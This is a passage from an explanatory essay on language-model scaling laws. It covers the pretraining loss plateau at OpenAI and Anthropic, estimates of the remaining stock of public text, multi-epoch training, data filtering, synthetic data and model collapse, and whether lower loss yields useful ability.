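The closely matching values in the two tables are the best clue to the cause of the plateau. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 0.904, o3 scored 0.902, and three successive Sonnets scored 0.279. Separate pretraining runs would be unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so the models in each group probably share a base model or use closely related ones. The companies improved them through post-training, which doesn't change the base model's pretraining loss.

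A chart with one point per product can therefore contain a long flat stretch when a company ran few new pretraining experiments at larger scale, and three Sonnets with the same loss do not represent three failed attempts to lower it.

The companies also used some of their improvements to make models cheaper. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line, below Opus in size, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had evidently found a way to get better predictions from a smaller model. If it had applied the same improvements to a new model the size of Opus, the curve would probably have fallen further. OpenAI faced the same choice between lower prices and lower loss when it released GPT-4o at a fifteenth of the input price it later charged for GPT-4.5.

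Reinforcement learning gave both companies a strong reason to choose this way. Raschka writes that pretraining never plateaued but became boring, while most attention went to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and to software that lets models act as agents. Mowshowitz likewise attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, to post-training and reasoning.

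GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence that scaling still worked during the plateau. OpenAI made it much larger, and its loss of 0.876 was lower than that of every OpenAI model released in the previous two years. When OpenAI returned to cheaper base models for o3, the loss rose to 0.902. If pretraining had reached a limit, the loss would not have fallen with the larger model and risen again with the cheaper ones. The loss may still have fallen by less than a scaling law predicts.

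The people who reported a slowdown in November 2024 were therefore right about the models they could use. The loss of OpenAI's released models had fallen by less than 0.01 in the 20 months since GPT-4, ignoring differences in tokeniser. Sutskever's statement that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued also fits these models, although OpenAI was already training one that would reach a lower loss.

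The curves cannot rule out that some large runs failed, because companies release the models that turn out well and a chart of releases omits the rest. If OpenAI tried several times to train a better base model in 2024 and 2025 and abandoned the results, the plateau would reflect difficulty as well as choice. Even then, the cause might have been faulty training, as proponents of the data view would suspect, or a lack of suitable text.

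### Why it fell again

More compute, better training methods and better data could each have lowered the loss in 2026, and a chart of loss against time doesn't show which of them did. In a scaling law, more compute moves a model along the curve, while a better method usually lowers the whole curve.

Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they account for most of the growth in models' ability, and that total training compute is now a far worse indicator of a model's ability than its loss is. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 study with Kaplan, is now Anthropic's chief architect. On the day Kaplan's post appeared, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases much less, 机器之心 reports.

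That limit is about 170 times the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Laws in California and New York use the same threshold to define a frontier model, and Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower. McCandlish's remark therefore supported the company's existing position, but it is also a specific claim about training runs that Anthropic knows first-hand.

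The remark makes it unlikely that Anthropic achieved its lower losses simply by using enormous runs. Its runs could still have grown somewhat, because a run of 10^25 operations and one nine times larger both fall under the limit. The remark also covers only the training of each model. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and machine-made training data. A company could use a great deal of compute to generate good text, then train a strong model on that text in a fairly small run, so the size of the final run would understate the total compute used.

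OpenAI's chart gives no compute figures, so the evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Pachocki wrote that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reads him as expecting breakthroughs in training algorithms, with help from AI. That forecast does not explain the fall in 2026. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI can lower the loss with a larger model, but we cannot tell from the published losses how much larger the 2026 models are.

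Better data probably contributed too. Raschka expects some future gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mixture, and a better mixture can change the curve itself. The amount of code would have an unusually large effect on a test made of code.

If better methods explain most of the fall, the acceleration is weak evidence about scale. It would show that developers had found a lower curve, which is compatible with the data view, since Hestness and colleagues had seen changes in architecture lower the curve in 2017. It would also suggest that the plateau had little to do with reaching the end of the heavy tail, because models kept learning structure from text once developers improved their methods.

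### Time is not compute

Both companies' charts have time on the horizontal axis, but a scaling law relates loss to parameters, text or compute, not to when a developer uses them. If a law holds exactly, but a developer trains every model with the same compute for three years and then increases it a hundredfold within a year, the chart will show a plateau followed by a steep drop. If results depart from the law, so that each tenfold increase in compute helps less than before, a developer that increases compute fast enough can still produce a steady downward line. So neither the plateau nor the acceleration tests the law directly.

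GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test, because OpenAI's naming convention suggests that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. To check its loss against a scaling law, we also need the floor for OpenAI's test code. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with his proposal. The floor should be below 0.732, since a model has already reached that loss.

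The next table gives the increase in compute that would explain each fall in loss if the training recipe had not changed. The calculations use three possible loss floors and the compute exponent of 0.15 from the published Chinchilla fit. The middle column repeats the GPT-4.5 calculation for the case where the new tokeniser produces 5% fewer tokens.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, new tokeniser | GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
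|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 2.2 times | 5.7 times | 80 times |
| 0.7 | 3.2 times | 13 times | 3,800 times |

Without a correction for the tokeniser, GPT-4.5 improved as much as the scaling law predicts for a two- or threefold increase in compute, rather than a tenfold one. If the loss has a floor of 0.6, a tenfold increase should have brought it down to 0.82, but the measured value was 0.876. Taken literally, these figures show a bend in the scaling curve, which might also help explain why Orion disappointed OpenAI.

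But a 5% difference in the number of tokens would remove most or all of the discrepancy if the floor is 0.6 or higher. The exponent also comes from a different company's models and from general text, and the exponent for OpenAI's code may be smaller. GPT-4.5 may have had too little code in its training data, and the tenfold figure is a naming convention, not a measurement. Because of these uncertainties, the comparison cannot establish a bend, but the published losses do not clearly confirm the scaling law either.

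The last column has the opposite problem. Depending on the floor, the fall in loss to GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to using anywhere from 10 to 3,800 times as much compute. OpenAI could have achieved a 10-fold gain with a larger run alone, but a 3,800-fold gain would almost certainly require better methods as well.

Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would be considerably better, but plotting one point per product would still mix different training recipes. For Claude, the chart might show loss falling with little increase in compute, which would reveal the effect of better methods but almost nothing about the slope of any one curve.

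To test the law, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, data mixture and tokeniser, then plot their excess loss against compute on logarithmic axes. If a carefully tuned large run landed above the line through the smaller ones, that would be evidence of a bend. Repeating the test with the recipes of 2023 and 2026 on the same data would separate the causes of the recent fall. Parallel lines would mean that better methods had only lowered the curve, while a steeper line for 2026 would mean that they had also changed the exponent, which the strongest form of the data view rules out.

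Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, because the lines would reveal how efficient their methods are. But they could publish the difference between the predicted and actual loss for each large run, including the failed ones. Developers use small runs to forecast a large run's loss before starting it, so OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have both numbers for each of their largest models. The differences would show whether the curve had bent, while revealing very little about how the models were trained.

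## What happens when new text runs out

A heavy tail gives models more to learn only if developers can find new text that contains it. If the supply of text stops growing, the Chinchilla formula can stay exactly right while progress slows almost to a halt.

### How much text there is

The estimate that researchers still cite in late 2026 comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by Epoch AI. It puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation has three steps:

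1. **Size:** Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.
2. **Quality:** Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
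3. **Repetition:** Models can learn from the same text more than once, so the team multiplies what remains by up to five.

The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated readings of the same tokens. Taking 10% to 40% of the median leaves only about 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens.

In 2024, the largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They assume that the stock grows by at most 10% a year and that developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run out sooner, in 2027 if they use five times as many tokens per parameter and in 2025 if they use a hundred times as many.

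The first version of the study, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. A revision moved the date four years later because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could match books and scientific papers as training text, and that training on repeated text worked. Another revision could easily move it again.

Other sources of human text would not help for long. Closed platforms and messaging apps hold perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy. Ten million people writing full-time could add 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", but they expect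 developers to get around the shortage with machine-made text, other kinds of data and methods that need less data.

### A second floor

If a developer keeps adding parameters to a model trained on a fixed amount of text, the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula, A/N^α, shrinks toward zero, but the data term, B/D^β, stays the same. The loss therefore can't fall below E + B/D^β, which is higher than E, the formula's limit with unlimited parameters and data.

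If D is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the data term with the 2022 constants is 410.7/(3 × 10^14)^0.28, or 0.036, so the second floor is 1.726.

| Parameters | Model-size term | Data term | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 0.029 | 0.036 | 1.756 | 0.066 |
| 15 trillion | 0.013 | 0.036 | 1.740 | 0.050 |
| 150 trillion | 0.006 | 0.036 | 1.732 | 0.042 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.036 | 1.726 | 0.036 |

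The first tenfold increase in parameters removes 24% of the excess loss and the second removes 15%. If the developer could also increase the amount of text, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 30%.

The formula also limits how much a developer can gain by adding parameters alone. When the developer divides compute in the best way, 1% more parameters and 1% more text lower the loss equally, so α times the model-size term equals β times the data term. The model-size term is then 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. Even an infinitely large model, which would remove the model-size term completely, would leave 1/1.82, or 55%, of the excess loss. A developer with enough text could reach the same loss with about 50 times more compute by increasing both parameters and text.

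This limit of about 50 times is the same for any amount of text, and the corrected constants give a similar limit of 56. Villalobos and colleagues' own calculation gives a limit of up to about 100 times. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 50-fold increase takes less than three years.

The Chinchilla formula is less reliable when text is fixed, because it adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, which implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* found, in models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, that extra text helped larger models more. A refined version of the paper's quanta-based formula, fitted to runs with up to 300 million distinct tokens, predicted the losses at 400 million with about a fifth of Chinchilla's error. This formula still has a second floor on loss,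 set by the amount of text, but at a different value.

### Reading the same text again

A developer without new text can train on the old text for several epochs, or complete passes. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much this helps. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

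They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and even unlimited passes are worth only 16 times. With a data exponent of 0.28, unlimited passes would reduce the data term to 46% of its original value, so repetition can lower the second floor but not remove it.

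This formula underestimates the loss under heavy repetition because its predicted loss can never rise. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits: it learns accidental details of that text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty that grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets.

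*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models that saw only new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

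They then used their fitted curves to find the best way to train on a fixed dataset. With 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss, however the developer divided it between model size and epochs. This is a stricter limit than the second floor, because the Chinchilla formula allows small gains forever.

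However, the number of times a model can usefully repeat its data depends heavily on the training method. With a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs. In Min's *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a 153-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens kept improving for 112 epochs with a smaller batch size and other settings tuned. Further changes, such as packing the documents into new sequences on each pass, extended this to 240 epochs. The two studies used different text and optimisers, so the comparison is rough, but a sixteenfold difference suggests that much of the apparent limit came from the training method.

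Larger datasets may also be worth repeating more times. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained language models for 100 epochs on datasets of 200 million to 2 billion tokens and found that the gains lasted for more epochs on the larger datasets. This contradicts the single value of R* that Muennighoff and colleagues used. The effect helps developers with trillions of tokens, but their models are also larger, and larger models overfit sooner on the same text.

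### Limited text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They restricted models to 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary training methods, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

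They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Models that start from different random settings tend to pick up different useful features of the same text, so together they predict better than one large model. Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave an estimated limit of 3.17. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models already did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text.

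An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every model in it has to process each query. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training one small model on the output of an ensemble of eight, together with the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

In a repeat of the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the ordinary and improved methods had nearly the same data exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, so the improvement was equivalent to multiplying the amount of text by a constant. If datasets would otherwise have grown 2.4-fold a year, a single 5.17-fold gain replaces a little under two years of growth. Developers would need to keep finding such gains to replace a growing supply of text.

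In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They built an ensemble by saving a copy of a model every two epochs, rather than training each member from scratch. They used each copy to help teach the next, and weighted the copies by how well their combined predictions matched new text. They cite Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Selsam described, as a reason to average over many explanations of the data. After 256 epochs, their loss was 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an ordinary ensemble with the same total training. Continuing to 960 epochs lowered it only to 2.987. They estimate that the reference method in Slowrun, a public benchmark for learning from limited text, would need 12.9 times as much text to match this final result.

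Some apparent gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and found that diffusion models made better use of repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reproduced this advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. But strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively, and removed most or all of the advantage.

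All these experiments used datasets thousands of times smaller than those leading models are trained on, and the methods may not be practical at full scale. The small batches that Min favours require many more training steps, which must run one after another. She extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens would need about 214 epochs to get close to its lowest loss. On about 6,000 GPUs, that would take more than 22 years. Min calls the figure illustrative, but training could take too long even for a company with plenty of chips.

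### Why rare items suffer most

Repetition helps least with the rare items that the data view depends on. Suppose a model has to see a quantum 100 times to learn it, and rereading a passage counts as seeing a new example. After one epoch, the model has learned the quanta that appear at least 100 times in the text. After four epochs, it has learned those that appear at least 25 times, as if it had read four times as much new text. After 100 epochs, it has learned every quantum that appears at least once. Further epochs add nothing, because the remaining quanta are not in the text.

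Rereading one passage also teaches a model less than reading several that state the same fact. If 100 documents mention a person's birthplace, the wording varies but the fact stays the same, so the model can learn which part matters. If only one document mentions it, the model can lower its training loss by memorising the sentence. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* shows that, in a simplified version of this problem, a model can rely almost entirely on details that are useless for new text.

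In the same study, hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The predictions that improved most were mostly continuations of words and phrases after unusual or messy passages, and the correct token was often a common one, such as "and" or a comma. This suggests that the model became better at using familiar patterns, not that it learned more rare facts.

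Collecting more web pages may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that were rare in one text collection were usually rare in the others, so a new collection mostly adds more examples of common facts. If a fact appears only once in everything people have published, scraping can't produce a second independent example, and strict quality filters can remove the only one. To get another, someone would have to write about the fact again or make an unpublished source available.

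### Has the law failed?

On the limit view, a shortage of text counts as a failure of scaling. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both Epoch AI's estimate and the corrected Chinchilla fit, said in 2024 that once developers reach the limit, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore" (Cheddar, *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out*). Sutskever made the same argument when he said there is only one internet.

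On the data view, the scaling law still holds when new text runs out. Its formula includes a term that shrinks as the amount of text grows, so that term stops shrinking when no new text is added. A developer who found more text of the same kind could resume progress along the old curve.

The two sides are describing different curves. The law relating loss to parameters and text can still hold when text runs short, but the simpler law relating loss to compute cannot, because it depends on text growing with compute. Developers and investors usually use the compute law to predict what a larger budget will buy, so the limit view gives them the better forecast. The data view is right about the cause, but the original formula has no penalty for overfitting, so it does not predict that additional compute can make a model worse.

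## How changing the data changes the curve

A developer who cannot find more text can still change what the text contains. If the loss curve gets its shape from the data, changing the data should change the curve predictably. Well-chosen examples should make the loss fall sooner, and text without rare items should make it level out.

### Choosing the most informative examples

Suppose a learner has to find a boundary on a line, and each example is a point labelled as left or right of it. After P random examples, the boundary must lie between the closest example on each side, and the gap between these two examples shrinks roughly as 1/P. Only those two examples matter, so a developer could discard the others before training without losing accuracy.

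*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates its inputs with a flat boundary in many dimensions. With P random examples, its error also falls as 1/P. If the developer keeps only the examples closest to the boundary, and discards a larger share as the collection grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. This reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data to collect. On the line, for example, halving the error still requires searching through twice as many points.

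Discarding a fixed share of the examples is not enough, because the error soon returns to a 1/P curve. The developer also needs an almost perfect way to rank examples. If the boundary used for ranking is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. When the initial collection is small, keeping the hardest examples is the wrong choice, because the learner has not yet learned the basics.

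In practice the gains were much smaller. Sorscher and colleagues trained image classifiers on three collections of photographs, and the error fell faster than a power law over the range they measured. But when they compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most worked poorly, and the best could remove only about 20% of the images without harm. ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because people had already curated it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails when a developer keeps 30% or less of the data, where the theory predicts the largest gains.

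How well a small, selected training set works also depends on what the model already knows. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects results for a 32-billion-parameter model that several teams had trained further on worked mathematics problems. On a competition exam, the model scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 problems selected from a pool of 59,000, and 53.3% after training on the whole pool. On the hardest questions alone, it scored 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. A small selection was enough for skills the model mostly had, but rarer skills still needed much more data.

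### Moving useful skills up the ranking

Language model developers more often change the mixture of text. Raising the share of mathematics or code moves those skills up the ranking, so a smaller model can learn them.

The quantization model lets us estimate the size of this effect. If α = 0.5, the k-th quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). Suppose that one quantum in a thousand concerns mathematics, at every level of rarity, and that the developer wants the model to learn a mathematical quantum at rank 1,000,000. The developer raises the share of mathematics in the text from 0.1% to 10%. Every mathematical quantum becomes 100 times as common, and the others become about 10% rarer.

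| | Mathematics at 0.1% | Mathematics at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| How often the chosen quantum helps | Once in 2.6 billion predictions | Once in 26 million |
| Its rank | 1,000,000 | About 44,000 |
| Parameters needed to reach it | 1 | 1/23 |
| Text needed to reach it | 1 | 1/100 |
| Mathematical text needed | 1 | 1 |
| Excess loss on the old mixture | 1 | 4.8 |

The rank falls by a factor of 23 rather than 100 because frequency changes faster than rank. With 23 times fewer parameters and 100 times less text, the model needs about 2,300 times less compute. It needs as much mathematical text as before, because the developer has removed only other material. The small model is as good at mathematics as the large one, but it predicts ordinary web text much worse (last row) because it never learns most of the other rare quanta.

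Re-weighting doesn't change the slope in this example. At any given size, the model reaches mathematical quanta 23 times further down the original list, so the curve for mathematics shifts sideways by a constant factor. The calculation treats quanta as independent, but a real model that had seen too little ordinary language would probably struggle to read math problems.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds thresholds of this kind in trained models. A model abruptly begins to learn knowledge that makes up a small part of the mixture once the model's size or the knowledge's share of the text passes a critical value. The threshold frequency follows a power law in model size, as the quantization model predicts.

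### Better text or better models?

If re-weighting is this powerful, some of the progress credited to algorithms may have come from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes this argument by comparing two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Their architectures are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, which the essay attributes mostly to large amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions in its training data. Llama 2 probably does better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. The essay offers no detailed evidence, but it proposes training old and new model recipes on both old and new text to see where the gains come from.

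A small-scale experiment in September 2026 combined published model recipes with public text collections, using one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (web pages selected by a trained classifier). The experimenters looked for the best model size at each budget, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations.

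Loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better models 3.7 times.

A model that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement are largely independent. However, their compute savings don't simply multiply. Moving from the 2019 recipe and collection to the 2025 ones improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44-fold.

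The largest runs used about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so the balance could be different for large models. Many recipe improvements keep large runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long inputs, benefits that don't show up in a small run. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations whose advantage grows with compute. The improvements it tested that help equally at every scale raise efficiency less than tenfold in total.

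The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are mostly questions in ordinary English. The 12-fold gain therefore partly reflects how closely the training text matches the benchmarks. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same web scrapes, so this source of progress is finite.

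### When filtering starts to hurt

Filtering raises the share of useful text by discarding the rest, along with any rare knowledge it contains. This loss affects only large models, because small ones could not have stored that knowledge anyway.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many epochs. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Even adding web documents with their words in random order eventually lowered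 the loss, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so part of its disadvantage came from heavy repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that training once on unfiltered text worked better than training 32 times on strictly filtered text, but concluded that a moderate filter would probably beat both. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that keeping the weaker text and labeling its quality worked better than discarding it, especially at higher compute.

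Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a common filtered version at about 10^30 operations. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest known pretraining runs, and they extrapolated from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive. Below that level of compute, filtering should still help. They also expect that false statements, if common enough, would do lasting harm because a model cannot tell them from true ones by style.

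### Text without a tail

Machine-generated text can lose rare items even if no one removes them on purpose. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model learns from another model's output. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

The tail disappears partly because the first model never saw all of it. A memorising learner like Hutter's knows the items only down to some rank k, which depends on how much data it saw, and its output contains nothing rarer. Developers often shorten the tail further by having models choose only among the likeliest tokens. If a second learner trains on T examples of this output and then faces real data, its error has two parts:

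error ≈ T^(−α/(1+α)) + k^(−α)

More machine-made text shrinks the first term but not the second. If α = 0.5 and the first model has learned 1,000 items, the missing items make up 2.4% of real data, so the error of a second model trained on its output can't fall below 2.4%. The rarest item in that output appears about once in 80,000 examples, so after a few times that many examples, more output barely reduces the error.

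When a tail really ends, the loss curve steepens. Here it flattens, because the items are missing only from the training text.

A tail can also become thinner without being cut off. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.9, frequencies proportional to k^(−1.5) become proportional to k^(−1.67), and the exponent for the amount of text drops from 0.33 to 0.30. The loss keeps falling, but more slowly, so in this model changing the tail can change the curve's slope as well as its height.

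Dohmatob and colleagues saw similar declines in trained networks. They trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task where large divisors are naturally rare. A second model trained on its output stopped improving early and failed to learn some divisors that the first had learned. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, had it complete passages, and trained the next version on those completions. The first round of output was still useful for training, but the second was much less useful.

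### What real text restores

Adding some real text brings the missing items back. If real examples make up a share π of the mixture, the theory predicts that the error will plateau for a long time and then fall again as (πT)^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is the same as for purely real data, but only the real examples count toward the total. With 2% real text, the plateau in the example above would last until about four million examples, 50 times as many as it takes for the rarest item in the output to appear. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed 2% of the original text into Llama 2's training data, performance declined much less and the curve had roughly the predicted shape.

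Their theory assumes that machine-made examples are correct but incomplete. Later theory allows them to be wrong and reaches a harsher conclusion. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of machine-made data keeps the error from ever falling below a certain level. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, reports that a share as low as 0.1% can halt progress, but adds that carefully accumulating data can prevent the worst outcomes.

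However, the floor may be low. The theory mostly concerns regression models, which fit one rule to both kinds of data. A language model that perfectly learned a mixture containing 0.1% machine-made documents would still assign every real document at least 99.9% of its true probability, which adds at most about 0.001 to the total loss on that document.

Large experiments have produced mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With larger amounts of training text, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on machine-written textbooks gave notably worse results. Mixing in one-third textbooks helped after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture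 with two-thirds textbooks did worse than ordinary web text.

A likely reason for the difference is that a rephrased page keeps the facts of a real document, while a generated textbook contains mostly what the model that wrote it had already learned. Rephrasing also varies the wording, which repeating the same page does not. Text rephrased by a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text rephrased by one with 8 billion. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on machine-made text, so their results do not rule out a decline over several rounds.

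Filtering the generated examples can also help. In the theory of *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, a reliable filter can prevent collapse even when a poor model generated them.

### A different curve for each dataset

Kang and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla formula to each mixture. The estimated floor changed with the training text, although every model predicted the same test text, so the floor can't measure only how unpredictable the test text is. It must also reflect how well the training data matches the test text, as well as errors in the fit.

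*LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds a similar dependence by comparing models' losses on different texts. Changing the training data substantially altered how loss on one text related to loss on another, while changing the architecture made very little difference. This supports the claim that models reflect their training data. The comparison doesn't cover how quickly loss falls with compute, so architecture may still affect that.

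The strongest evidence is that changing the data changes the curve's height and where it levels out. These changes support the data view's mechanism, but they do not settle what determines the exponent, because the data can also set the height under the superposition and softmax explanations. The changes of slope in this section come from image classifiers and simplified theories. Nobody has yet shown that thinning the tail of natural text changes a large language model's exponent by the predicted amount.

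These results also rule out a single fixed scaling law. A developer who changes the training text with each new model moves from one curve to another, which may explain part of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Models can therefore keep improving from one generation to the next after any single curve has flattened, as long as developers keep finding ways to improve the text. Re-weighting alone cannot sustain this improvement for long, because the share of mathematics, for example, can rise a hundredfold from 0.1% to 10%, but only tenfold after that.

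## Whether lower loss still brings useful ability

Better text and better methods can keep lowering the loss, but people use language models to get working code, correct answers and sound advice. A power law in the loss does not guarantee any of these. The rarer things a model learns as its loss falls may be valuable skills or trivia.

### What a power law leaves out

In the quantization model, a quantum's importance depends on how often it helps to predict text, but users have other priorities. Suppose that α = 0.5 and a model grows from 1,000 quanta to 10,000. The share of predictions that depend on something it hasn't learned falls from 2.4% to 0.8%. The loss falls by the same amount whether the 9,000 new quanta are the middle names of minor politicians or techniques for proving theorems. Hardly anyone would notice the names, but the proof techniques could make the larger model far more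 valuable than the smaller one.

Averaging over tokens can hide an important improvement. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002. If personal names make up 1% of tokens, another model that raises the probability of the right name from 10% to 12% reduces its average loss by about eight times as much.

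A more radical argument starts from the spectral theory, in which a power law in the data's variances produces a power law in the loss. The variances depend only on how pairs of measurements, such as the brightness of two pixels, vary together. Any data with the same variances should therefore give the same loss curve, even if it contains nothing a person would find meaningful.

Data with no recognisable objects can give a linear learner the same scaling curve as data that has them. We can describe any photograph as a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad bands to fine ripples. In nearly all natural photographs, finer waves are weaker, following a power law. Shifting each wave sideways by a random amount leaves its strength unchanged but turns faces and trees into cloud-like shapes. A linear learner trained to reconstruct the images would therefore improve at the same rate on the original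 and the shifted photographs.

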